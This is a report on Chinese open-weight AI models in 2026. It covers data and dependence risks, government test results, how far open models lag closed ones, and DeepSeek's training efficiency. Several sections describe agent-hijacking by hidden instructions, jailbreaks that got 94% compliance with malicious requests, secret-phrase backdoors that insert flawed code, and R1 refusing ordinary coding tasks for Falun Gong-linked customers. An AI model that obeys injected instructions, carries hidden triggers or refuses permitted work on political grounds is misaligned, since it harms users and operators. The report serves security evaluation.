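### Hosted services and downloaded weights

Some of the warnings apply only to services that Chinese companies run. Anyone who uses DeepSeek's own app sends their prompts to DeepSeek. In April 2025 the Select Committee reported that Americans' data was reaching China through infrastructure connected to a company on a US list of Chinese military companies, according to HSToday's *DeepSeek Exposed as CCP Tool for Espionage and Export Control Evasion*.

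Running downloaded weights avoids this, because the software that runs them controls whether anything leaves the machine. But anything the developer trained into the model comes with the weights, including political bias and security weaknesses. The data risk also returns if the company lets the model act as an agent with access to email or the internet, because an attacker could trick the agent into sending data out.

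### Low prices and dependence

In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 cost $4.81, though both scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The comparison comes from *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. The paper describes several kinds of Chinese state support. For example, Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia have offered to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by as much as half, and the government subsidises customers' use of the models. Prices are also low because Chinese consumers are reluctant to pay for software.

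An American company that hosts Kimi itself in Virginia pays American prices for electricity and chips, so cheap power in Gansu doesn't lower its running costs. It benefits from Chinese subsidies mainly by getting the weights for free.

The House chairmen say that leading Chinese developers survive heavy losses with help from state funds and state-owned shareholders. WireScreen (2026), which traces the ownership of Chinese companies, found money from founders, technology platforms and the state in five AI start-ups, in different proportions. Private investors can cover losses too. Z.ai listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and by July its market value was about $65 billion, compared with 2025 revenue of $105 million.

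The chairmen see a deliberate strategy behind the low prices. They quote researchers at a Chinese state academy who describe combining "low-cost technology exports" with "high-stickiness ecosystem binding". In *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, Cheung and Wang (2026) also call China's support for open weights deliberate, but they describe it as a response to the country's shortage of computing power. Luong leaves open whether China chose openness or was forced into it. Either way, customers could become dependent on Chinese models. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, argues that this dependence gives the Communist Party leverage even when no one in Beijing acts.

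For companies that run downloaded weights, that leverage is mostly over future models. In July 2026, Beijing was reportedly considering limits on foreign access that might cover open-weight models as well as closed ones, according to RANE's *Beijing Explores Potential Export Restrictions on Advanced AI Models* (2026). By August, Cheung and Wang saw officials converging on a tiered system in which developers could release basic models freely, frontier models would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay in China.

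A company cut off in this way would keep its old model but eventually have to switch. DoorDash's estimate of six months at most suggests that switching is a much smaller job than replacing radios on cell towers. A hospital or power company with fewer engineers might take longer.

American suppliers can also cut customers off. RANE notes that on 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department blocked foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, days after their release. This risk strengthens the European case for running open weights locally, even Chinese ones.

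Luong is more concerned that adoption strengthens Chinese industry. Developers improve one another's open models, and by the end of 2025 they had posted more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen on Hugging Face. Chinese factories that use these models also generate data for training better ones. But an American company that runs Qwen privately adds little to either process, because Alibaba sees neither its data nor its fine-tuned model.

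### Models under other names

Anysphere sold its Cursor model, Composer 2, under its own name, and the public learned it was built on a Moonshot model only after an independent developer identified it, IANS reported. The chairmen argue that such derivatives are harder to trace than telecoms equipment, because a company can download a model once, rename it and build it into products that other companies use. Because the weights are free, spending records are little help in tracing them.

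One proposal is an "AI bill of materials", which would tell buyers which models a product contains. Buyers who don't know the base model can't look up its known faults, whether it came from a Chinese developer or from Mistral, so there is a good case for labelling even if Chinese origin adds no special risk.

### Chinese law and political answers

Chinese rules require generative AI services to "adhere to core socialist values" and ban content that could undermine national unity. Providers must also explain their training data and algorithms to the authorities, according to CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). In an April letter to Airbnb, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee put censorship and manipulated answers first among three categories of risk.

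In September 2025, CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, according to *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by its parent agency, NIST. Overall, the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. The testers asked the models 190 questions about Chinese history and politics, according to iHLS. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* reported that, in one dataset, DeepSeek's V3.1 matched such narratives in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones.

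These rates are for questions about Chinese history and politics, which a guest asking Airbnb for a refund is unlikely to raise. They matter much more for a product that teaches history or summarises the news.

The chairmen also cite Chinese military documents, including a July tender that required a cyber training centre to use DeepSeek. Anyone can download DeepSeek's weights, so the tender alone is not evidence that the company works with the army.

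### Agent hijacking and harmful requests

AI agents read emails, web pages and files as they work. In an agent hijacking attack, as CAISI explains, an attacker hides instructions in that material to make the agent do something harmful. In the September 2025 tests, agents using R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely to follow such instructions than agents using American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details. When the testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting past a model's refusals, R1-0528 answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

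A newer Chinese model resisted hijacking far better. In its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI put the model in a simulated office with made-up emails, calendar entries and documents. Testers tried 31 publicly known attacks in practice runs, chose the most effective one for each model and situation, and then measured how often it worked. No attack succeeded against GLM-5.2. In a narrower test, an automated system developed new attacks for a single malicious task. GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models CAISI tested, but not as long as the American closed models.

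GLM-5.2 did less well on harmful requests. It refused most openly malicious questions about hacking, even when testers used public jailbreaks, but never refused any of ten tasks that involved building a working exploit. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

Susceptibility to hijacking is therefore not a fixed trait of Chinese models. The remaining gap may not be due to origin, because CAISI tested American closed models with their service-level safeguards on but ran GLM-5.2's weights on its own servers without such safeguards. A fairer test of whether origin matters would compare Chinese open-weight models with American open-weight models of similar ability.

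### Insecure code after political prompts

CrowdStrike, an American security company, tested whether politically sensitive words affected the code that DeepSeek-R1 wrote. It paired each of 50 coding tasks with 121 descriptions of the customer, such as a financial institution in Tibet or an organisation run by Uyghurs. The descriptions had nothing to do with the tasks. CrowdStrike ran each combination five times, which produced 30,250 answers per model, and had another AI model judge how secure the code was. It ran R1's weights directly, so filters on DeepSeek's service could not affect the results.

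R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time without any such description, and 27.2% of the time when the customer was an industrial control system based in Tibet. That is a relative increase of 43%, which CrowdStrike describes as "almost 50%". The Tibet figure comes from only 250 answers, so chance could move it by about five percentage points either way. It is also one of 121 combinations, some of which would look unusually bad by chance. But CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong (a religious movement banned in China), and this pattern is harder to attribute to chance.

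The judge is another source of error. It agreed with a human reviewer on whether code was vulnerable in 91% of the 85 answers both checked. Random mistakes would tend to hide a difference between customers, but a judge biased by words like "Tibet" could create one.

R1 also refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time, while Western models almost always complied. R1's reasoning traces often contained a detailed plan for the task before the refusal. CrowdStrike concluded that DeepSeek had trained this behaviour into the weights, so running the model on an American server would not remove it.

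CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek set out to produce insecure code. It suggests that training R1 to follow the party line may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities, which then affected unrelated work. A smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers often showed stronger biases than R1. A product can therefore inherit these problems from a Chinese model even if its base model is American.

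CrowdStrike's results are for R1, which dates from January 2025, so they don't establish how newer Chinese models behave. Political bias also isn't confined to China. In *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, Uren (2025) discussed CrowdStrike's findings alongside the behaviour of Grok, the model from Elon Musk's AI company.

### What tests can miss

The chairmen warn that Chinese models may differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". A developer could in principle train a model to behave normally until it sees a secret phrase, and then to insert a flaw into the code it writes. CrowdStrike found its effect because political topics were an obvious place to look. Testers would be very unlikely to guess a random phrase, since there are about six billion billion possible four-word phrases in a vocabulary of 50,000 words.

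If a model wrote safe code in all of 30,000 independent trials, testers could be 95% confident that it fails on fewer than about 1 in 10,000 prompts of that kind, but they would have learned very little about other prompts. With the weights, researchers can also look for hidden behaviour inside the model, though they have no method that is sure to find it.

American models could contain secret triggers too. The argument that Chinese models carry a greater risk of them depends on who might want to plant one and whether a government could force a developer to do it, and testing a model can't establish either. CrowdStrike advises companies to test coding assistants thoroughly in the setting where they will use them. Companies can also limit what an agent can access, which helps whether its faults are deliberate or accidental.

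### Replies from China and from American users

Chinese officials present open models as a form of international cooperation. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said "we must" encourage open source and sharing, but in the same speech he also called for AI to be secure and controllable (Webster, 2026, *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*). The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reported in *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) that Chinese industry experts called the committees' inquiry into DoorDash politically driven and said it would raise costs for American companies and consumers.

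The heads of two American companies, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase and the AI start-up Lindy, have publicly promoted Chinese models as a way to save money, Slashdot reported. CAISI's 2025 tests cast doubt on those savings, because one American model performed about as well as DeepSeek's best for 35% less. But in its 2026 tests, CAISI found that DeepSeek V4 cost less than other models of similar ability.

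Users can also change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it, as Airbnb and Anysphere have done. If users dislike how a model answers questions about Taiwan, they can train it to answer differently and check the result. Fine-tuning is much less reliable for fixing a fault they don't know about.

Some critics have interests of their own. OpenAI, which competes with Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), drew attention to the company's $1.4 billion in state investment, as reported in The Standard's *OpenAI says China’s Zhipu AI gaining ground amid Beijing’s global AI push*. The House committees consulted American AI developers during their investigation. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick used CAISI's 2025 results to argue that "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted".

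Outsiders can check some of the evidence. CrowdStrike published the trigger words it used, and R1's weights are public, so anyone with enough computing power, including DeepSeek, can run a similar experiment. Outsiders cannot check CAISI's hijacking benchmark, which is private, or the House report's classified annex.

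## How far open-weight models trail closed ones in coding and reasoning

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in 2026 range from six weeks to ten months. Toner's adaptation buffer could therefore provide barely enough time to patch software or most of a year to prepare. Much of the spread comes from which tests researchers choose and how they match one model to another.

### From test scores to months

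Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Raw scores are hard to combine, because benchmarks differ in difficulty and few models have taken all of them. Item response theory, a method developed for exams, gets round this by estimating the difficulty of the questions and the ability of the test-takers together. In the version that CAISI (2026) used to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, the chance that a model solves a task is

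1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. If they are equal, the chance is 50%. A program then finds the values of θ and δ that best fit all the results.

The research institute Epoch AI builds its Epoch Capabilities Index in a similar way. Its scale also accounts for how well each benchmark separates models of similar ability, as scaling01 explains.

Moonshot released the open-weight model Kimi K2.6 on 20 April 2026, and Epoch AI gives it a score of 151.60. The first closed model to reach that level was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which came out on 18 November 2025 and has a score of 153.45. Measured by release dates, the lag was 153 days, or about five months.

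But Gemini 3 Pro scores slightly higher than Kimi K2.6. The most recent frontier model that Kimi outscored is OpenAI's GPT-5, which dates from 7 August 2025 and scored 150.00. Matching Kimi to GPT-5 gives a lag of 8.4 months. A straight line between the scores of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro reaches Kimi's score in late September 2025, which gives a lag of 6.8 months. All three estimates of the lag use the same scores.

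The scores are also uncertain. Epoch AI's range for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, which includes the scores of both GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, models released more than eight months apart. To account for this, Epoch AI recalculates the scale many times from random resamples of the benchmark results. It counts an open model as having caught up with a closed one if the open model scores higher in at least 5% of the resamples.

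Epoch AI repeats the comparison for every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026 and finds an average lag of four months. The 5% rule favours open models. If Epoch AI counted only closed models that the open model had outscored, the average would be six months.

### Why the estimates differ

In May 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier, twice the average lag Epoch AI found for roughly the same period. Using Epoch AI's stricter rule would halve the difference between the two estimates. Much of the rest probably comes from the choice of tests.

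DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 Pro was about as capable as GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which were then about two months old. CAISI found it closer to GPT-5. V4 Pro was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5, the best model in the comparison, on six of CAISI's nine benchmarks. It trailed by 33 to 39 points on the other three: PortBench, in which a model rewrites a software tool in another programming language; ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles; and a set of hacking challenges.

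On CAISI's scale, V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93% of the time.

PortBench and the version of ARC-AGI-2 that CAISI used are not public. This matters because a public benchmark's questions or answers may be in a model's training data, a problem known as contamination. Even without them, a developer can train the model on tasks that closely resemble the benchmark's questions. In both cases the score rises more than the model's general ability.

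A 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks measured how long open models took to match each score a closed model had reached. The lag was about four to six months on the nine public benchmarks and eight to ten months on the eight private ones. Epoch AI warns that its index may understate the lag because open models tend to do worse on private tests.

CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 shows the same pattern in coding. The table lists percentage scores for two Chinese models and two closed American ones.

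| Benchmark | Task | Access | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PortBench | Rewriting software tools | Private | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported software faults | Public | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| FrontierScience | Olympiad-level science | Public | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | Public | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
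| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | Public | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. But it scored 19 points below Opus 4.8 on PortBench, and CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Differences in difficulty, as well as contamination, could also explain why the gap is wider on private benchmarks. The mathematics test is so easy for these models that it barely separates them, whether or not they have seen the questions. Private benchmarks are often newer and harder, so they can show larger differences. But V4 Pro trailed by even more on CAISI's public hacking challenges than on the private PortBench. To isolate the effect of contamination, researchers would need public and private questions of the same kind and difficulty.

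Private tests could make the lag look longer than it is, for two reasons. Testers who want to keep their questions from Chinese developers often run those developers' models through other hosting companies, whose versions sometimes perform slightly worse. And to test a closed model, they usually have to send the questions to its developer's servers.

The gap also depends on the kind of task. In July 2026, scaling01 put Kimi K3 about 1.5 months behind the American frontier on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. On Epoch AI's scale, using a preliminary score, the lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. Agent tasks and short coding problems, on which Kimi K3 did very well, made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index at the time. Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 in a web page design contest, but in advanced mathematics it trailed GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

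Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, and Fable 5 on 12. Of those 35 benchmarks, 24 tested agents or vision and none tested advanced mathematics. In September, open models were about seven months behind closed ones at understanding photographs of furniture assembly, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. Epoch AI's October estimate for hacking was similar. Open models may therefore show almost no lag in building web pages but a long one in mathematics.

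### Objections to CAISI's method

CAISI gives equal weight to five fields: hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. In the V4 Pro evaluation, ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles, was the only test of abstract reasoning, so it counted for as much as three mathematics benchmarks combined. Hacking also had only one benchmark, and CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score on it from a subset of the challenges. These were two of the three tests on which the model did worst.

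The weights are defensible, since three mathematics tests on which every model scores above 90% are of little use for telling which model is best. But another equally defensible set of weights could move the estimate by some months.

In its July evaluation, CAISI found GLM-5.2 about level with GPT-5.2, which had come out six months earlier. That lag is two months shorter than V4 Pro's, but the difference does not necessarily show that Chinese developers gained ground, because CAISI had dropped ARC-AGI-2 from its set of tests. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored slightly lower than V4 Pro, a difference well within the margin of error.

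Another objection is that a single ability score hides uneven skills. A model that is excellent at mathematics and poor at hacking gets a score in between, which underestimates its mathematics and overestimates its hacking. Epoch AI's index has this weakness too.

CAISI also ran each agent with the same basic software and a fixed token budget, which makes the comparison even but may keep some models from performing at their best. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5–10% lower without a prompt that Z.ai recommends, so CAISI used the prompt.

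CAISI is part of the US Commerce Department, whose secretary has used its results to argue against Chinese models. Outsiders also cannot rerun PortBench. However, CAISI chose its tests for V4 Pro before it saw the results. It ran the weights on its own servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings and reproduced the company's published score on GPQA Diamond, which makes a faulty setup unlikely.

Independent work also supports the GLM-5.2 estimate. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, used a different set of agent and coding tests and likewise found that GLM-5.2 overtook GPT-5.2 after six months. The Artificial Analysis index again gives a shorter lag. On that index GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, a model only 3.4 months older, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

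### Where the models stood in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, moved to a harder version of its Intelligence Index in October 2026. Version 5 combines nine tests that cover coding, office and research work by agents, scientific reasoning, knowledge and reading professional documents. The company's newer Progress Index uses item response theory to estimate general ability.

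The table gives November scores for the leading open-weight models and for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. The open models' scores come from two Artificial Analysis rankings, *开放权重模型比较* and *Comparisons of Large Open Source AI Models (>150B)*. A dash marks a score missing from these rankings.

| Model | Developer's country | Weights | Intelligence Index | Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | US | Closed | 65 | – |
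| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | Open | 46 | 341 |
| Tencent Hy4 | China | Open | – | 327 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | China | Open | 33 | 324 |
| GLM-5.3 | China | Open | 32 | 323 |
| Inkling 2 Small | US | Open | 31 | – |
| Ling 3.1 Flash | China | Open | 30 | 322 |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | China | Open | 30 | 321 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | Open | 26 | – |
| Beam 1.0 | US | Open | 18 | – |

The best open model was 19 points behind Fable 5.2. Including the other leading closed models, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4, could only widen that gap, because it is measured from the highest-scoring closed model. In November, ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI-2 test, verified a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra. CAISI had measured 46% on the test for DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring, though newer Chinese models may do much better.

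In September the gap on the Intelligence Index was only three points, according to Mozilla. Both the index and the leading closed model changed before the gap reached 19 points, so the increase doesn't show that open models suddenly fell far behind. A harder test can separate models that scored close together on an easier one. Even an earlier, smaller revision lowered Kimi K2.6's score from 54 in April (Artificial Analysis, *Recent open weights model launches*, 2026) to 43 in June (Artificial Analysis, *GLM-5.2 is the new leading open weights model*, 2026). Converting the 19-point gap into months would require version 5 scores for the closed models of early and mid-2026.

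Kimi K3.1 Pro also leads the second-best open model by 14 points on the Progress Index, while the seven open models below it are within eight points of one another. If Moonshot had kept Kimi's weights closed, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, the best open model would have scored 14 points lower. Estimates of the open-weight lag can therefore depend on whether one company releases its weights.

### Mistral's standing

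When Mistral previewed Large 4 in October, it described the model as competitive with the strongest open models in the world and "significantly outperforming" any from the US or Europe. By the release, it was promoting Large 4 as the best open model built in the West, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026).

Large 4 looks weaker on the independent scores. It is 20 points behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, and six or seven behind the best models from DeepSeek and Z.ai. It also trails Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small, but is well ahead of Reflection's Beam 1.0 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which scored 14. Mistral also claims, more narrowly, that Large 4 is the best open-weight model for coding and cyber defence. A composite index isn't enough to refute that claim, although several of its nine tests involve coding.

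Gains on one kind of task do not always carry over to others. The extra training before release raised Large 4's score on one coding test by 13 percentage points, but it raised the model's Intelligence Index score only from 25 to 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*.

Mistral was closer to the leading models in late 2024. Its Large 2 model of November 2024 scored 128.5 on the version of the index that Epoch AI published in October 2025, within a point of the November 2024 version of GPT-4o and slightly above Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model. DeepSeek's V3, released a month after Large 2, scored 132.3. Large 4 puts Mistral back among the serious open-weight developers, but a European organisation that wants the most capable open model still has to use a Chinese one.

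### The lag since DeepSeek R1

OpenAI began the era of reasoning models with o1-preview in September 2024. DeepSeek released R1 just over four months later, in January 2025. R1 matched o1-preview on some benchmarks but was still about 12 points behind on the composite that Cloutier and colleagues calculated. An updated version of R1 closed that gap in May 2025, eight and a half months after o1-preview.

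Whether open models had caught up depended on the test. On WeirdML, a private benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems, they had still not matched OpenAI's first reasoning models after 11 months, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* By then, OpenAI had released the more capable o3.

Open models improved quickly in absolute terms over the same year. On SWE-Bench Verified, CAISI measured 25% for the original R1, 45% for the May 2025 version and 56% for Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released that November. But Anthropic's Opus 4, released more than five months before Kimi K2 Thinking, scored 67%. Closed models were improving too, and open models needed much of this progress just to keep pace.

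Cloutier and colleagues think the lag is shrinking. They divide the history of language models into three eras (early scaling, reasoning and agents) and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. They find that this time roughly halves with each era. In the agent era, Kimi K2.6 overtook Anthropic's Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months.

The halving depends on the choice of starting model. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks after Opus 4.5 and scored higher on the same tests, and open models took six months to pass it. Measured from GPT-5.2, the time fell only from 8.5 months to six. Three eras are also very little data for projecting a trend.

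Other measurements suggest that the gap has widened. Epoch AI's average lag was three months between January 2023 and October 2025 and four months in early 2026, though the first period is much longer than the second. The analysis of 17 benchmarks found that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 and had since grown on both public and private tests. Together, these results do not establish a steady trend in either direction.

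The lag also changes abruptly whenever someone releases a strong model. In June 2026, the best open model, GLM-5.2, was nine points behind Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. In July, Kimi K3 cut the gap to three points, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. A trend measured just before or after such a release could be misleading.

### Closed models that nobody outside can use

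All these estimates count from a model's public release, but a closed developer may have had the model for months by then. Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and selected outside organisations got access on 7 April. The public got Fable 5, a closely related model, only in June. Moonshot announced its Kimi K3 model 37 days after Fable 5's release, but nearly five months after Anthropic's staff got access to Mythos Preview. By scaling01's estimates, Kimi K3 was still weaker, scoring about 155.5 on Epoch AI's scale against 161 for Mythos Preview.

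Cloutier and colleagues calculate that if Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, it took 114 days to release Fable 5. Adding those days to Epoch AI's four-month estimate would nearly double the lag, but this is too simple as a general correction because open developers also need time between finishing a model and publishing its weights. Closed companies' delays have probably been longer, though, partly because they do more safety testing.

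Such delays are not new. After it finished training GPT-4, OpenAI waited 218 days to release it. The delays therefore make the true lag longer but do not necessarily change its trend.

The relevant lag depends on the question. A hospital preparing for attackers who use downloaded models needs to know how soon after a public warning those models will become available. A government that wants to know which country leads in AI research should measure the lag from when the developers first had their models, and include closed Chinese models such as Qwen4-Max, which the open-weight comparisons leave out.

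The usual estimates also look backwards, measuring the age of the closed models that today's open ones can match. Estimating how long today's best closed models will keep their lead requires a forecast. In July, scaling01 projected from past trends that Chinese models would reach the level of Mythos Preview around March 2027, with a 90% range of late December 2026 to mid-June 2027. That would be 11 months after Mythos Preview's limited release, about twice the backward-looking lag for Kimi K3 on the same scale.

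### A test that could settle the dispute

The best evidence would come from tasks that resemble paid work and that no model developer has seen, such as several days' work on a company's private code. Testers would run the open models on their own servers, give every model the same budget and let each developer choose the software that turns its model into an agent. Testing the closed models would send the tasks to their developers' servers, so testers would need new tasks for each round.

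They would also have to test older closed models before their developers retire them, because measuring the lag means finding which past frontier model an open-weight model matches.

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, would be a good first model to test. The lag would be around four months if it performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, and around nine months if it only matched Opus 4.6, from February. Measuring how much further ahead the closed developers are in private would also require testing their unreleased models on the same tasks and publishing the dates those models finished training.

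## How DeepSeek and others trained strong models with less compute

DeepSeek trained V3, the base model for R1, in under two months on 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). The H800 was a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, with slower connections between chips. In DeepSeek's own tests, V3 performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. DeepSeek saved compute mostly by doing less arithmetic for each token.

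### How much computation V3 needed

A common rule of thumb for the cost of pretraining is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Each active parameter takes part in about two operations, a multiplication and an addition, when the model processes a token. Working out how to adjust the weights afterwards takes about four more. V3 has 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

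6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 operations

A dense model uses all its parameters for every token. Such a model with 671 billion parameters, trained on the same text, would have needed about 6.0 × 10^25 operations, 18 times as many as V3. This comparison exaggerates the saving, because a dense model of that size would probably be better than V3.

Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, from July 2024, is a fairer comparison. It is dense, has 405 billion parameters and scored somewhat lower than V3 on Epoch AI's index. Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, 11 to 12 times as many as V3 required.

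DeepSeek's chip-hours fit this estimate. The company reported 2.664 million H800 hours for pretraining, so each chip must have averaged about 340 trillion operations a second. That is roughly a third of the chip's peak speed for 16-bit numbers, an ordinary rate for a large training run. DeepSeek could therefore have done the final run with the hardware it described.

### Routing tokens to experts

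Each layer of a language model has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes the result. A mixture of experts replaces the single feed-forward network with many smaller ones, called experts. Most of V3's layers have 256 experts, plus one shared expert that processes every token.

A small component called the router scores the 256 experts for each token, and the model runs only the eight with the highest scores. It then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. If it ran only two experts, with scores of 0.9 and 0.6, their outputs would count for 60% and 40% of the total.

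Without correction, a router tends to favour a few experts. These experts get more training, become better and attract still more tokens, while others learn almost nothing. Training also slows down because every chip must wait for the busiest one. Developers usually penalise the model for uneven routing, but a strong penalty makes the model worse at its main task.

DeepSeek gave each expert an adjustable bonus that affects which experts the router picks but not how much their outputs count. After each training step, the bonus falls slightly for overloaded experts and rises for underused ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 896 experts per layer, too many for small fixed adjustments to work well. Moonshot therefore calculates the adjustments directly from the scores in each batch, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*.

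Routing also creates traffic between chips, because the experts are spread across them. On the H800's slow connections, moving tokens between servers would have taken about as long as the computation. DeepSeek sent each token to at most four servers and scheduled the work so that chips could compute on some tokens while transferring others.

All the experts have to stay in memory, because the next token may need any of them. Moonshot's product site, Kimi (2026), recommends running K3 on at least 64 linked chips.

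### Compressing the attention memory

In the attention step, the model computes three lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the keys of all earlier tokens, then blends those tokens' values, giving more weight to closer matches. The model stores keys and values in a cache to avoid recalculating them. This cache grows with every token, and on long texts it can limit how many users a server can handle at once.

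DeepSeek introduced **multi-head latent attention** in V2, in 2024. The model stores one short list of numbers per token, c, and reconstructs the keys and values from it:

c = A × h, keys = B × c, values = C × c

Here h is the layer's current representation of the token, and A, B and C are matrices that the model learns in training. A second, very short list records the token's position.

K3 also uses latent attention in some of its layers. Each layer has 96 attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel. For each token, ordinary attention would store a 128-number key and a 128-number value for every head, or 24,576 numbers per layer. Latent attention stores 576, nearly 43 times fewer.

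This makes a model cheaper to run but does little to reduce the cost of pretraining. It saves more in reinforcement learning, where the model writes huge numbers of long answers.

### Attending to fewer tokens

Latent attention shrinks each entry in the cache, but the model still compares each new token with all earlier ones. DeepSeek added **sparse attention** in V3.2, released in 2025. A small component that uses little compute scores the earlier tokens, and the main attention step uses only the 2,048 with the highest scores, or 1.6% of a 128,000-token text. The scoring component still has to process every earlier token, so total compute falls by less than this percentage implies.

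V4 also combines the cache entries of neighbouring tokens. Some layers combine several tokens into each entry and then select the most relevant entries. Others combine many more tokens into each entry and use all the entries. On a text of a million tokens, V4 Pro needs 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the cache that V3.2 needs, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), although V4 Pro has more active parameters.

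Moonshot instead used a form of linear attention in 69 of K3's 93 layers, according to *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026). Each head in these layers keeps a table of 128 by 128 numbers. As the model reads each token, it fades some of the old contents and writes in new information, so the table never grows. But a table of that size can't preserve every detail of a long text, so the other 24 layers use latent attention and keep an entry for every token.

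The memory saving is large on long texts. By codepointer's figures, K3's growing cache takes about 28 gigabytes for a million tokens, compared with 107 gigabytes if all 93 layers used latent attention. On texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens, K3 uses more memory than that alternative because its fixed tables take up space from the start.

### Training with 8-bit numbers

Developers usually train models with 16-bit numbers. Switching to 8 bits halves the memory each number needs and can in theory double the speed of the arithmetic, but 8 bits can represent only 256 different values.

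Rounding is a particular problem when a few numbers are much larger than the rest. Suppose a format could store only whole numbers from −100 to 100. To store 10,000, the computer would have to divide every value by 100, so a typical value of 30 would become 0.3 and round to zero. DeepSeek reduced this problem by giving each group of 128 values passing through the model its own scale, so that an outlier affects only its own group. It also gave each 128-by-128 block of weights a separate scale.

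The H800 also loses precision when it adds up long lists of 8-bit products. In one DeepSeek test that added 4,096 products, the error reached nearly 2%. DeepSeek fixed this by moving the running total to a more precise part of the chip after every 128 products. It also kept the most sensitive components, including the router and the attention step, at higher precision. In trials on two smaller models, the training loss (a measure of prediction error) stayed within 0.25% of the loss with 16-bit training.

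Meta's figures for Llama 3.1 suggest that nearly all of V3's saving in chip-hours came from its smaller number of active parameters, not from 8-bit training. Meta reported 30.84 million H100 hours for its 405-billion-parameter model, which works out at about 340 trillion operations a second per chip, roughly the same rate as on DeepSeek's chips. The 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling probably made up for the time that V3 lost moving tokens between experts.

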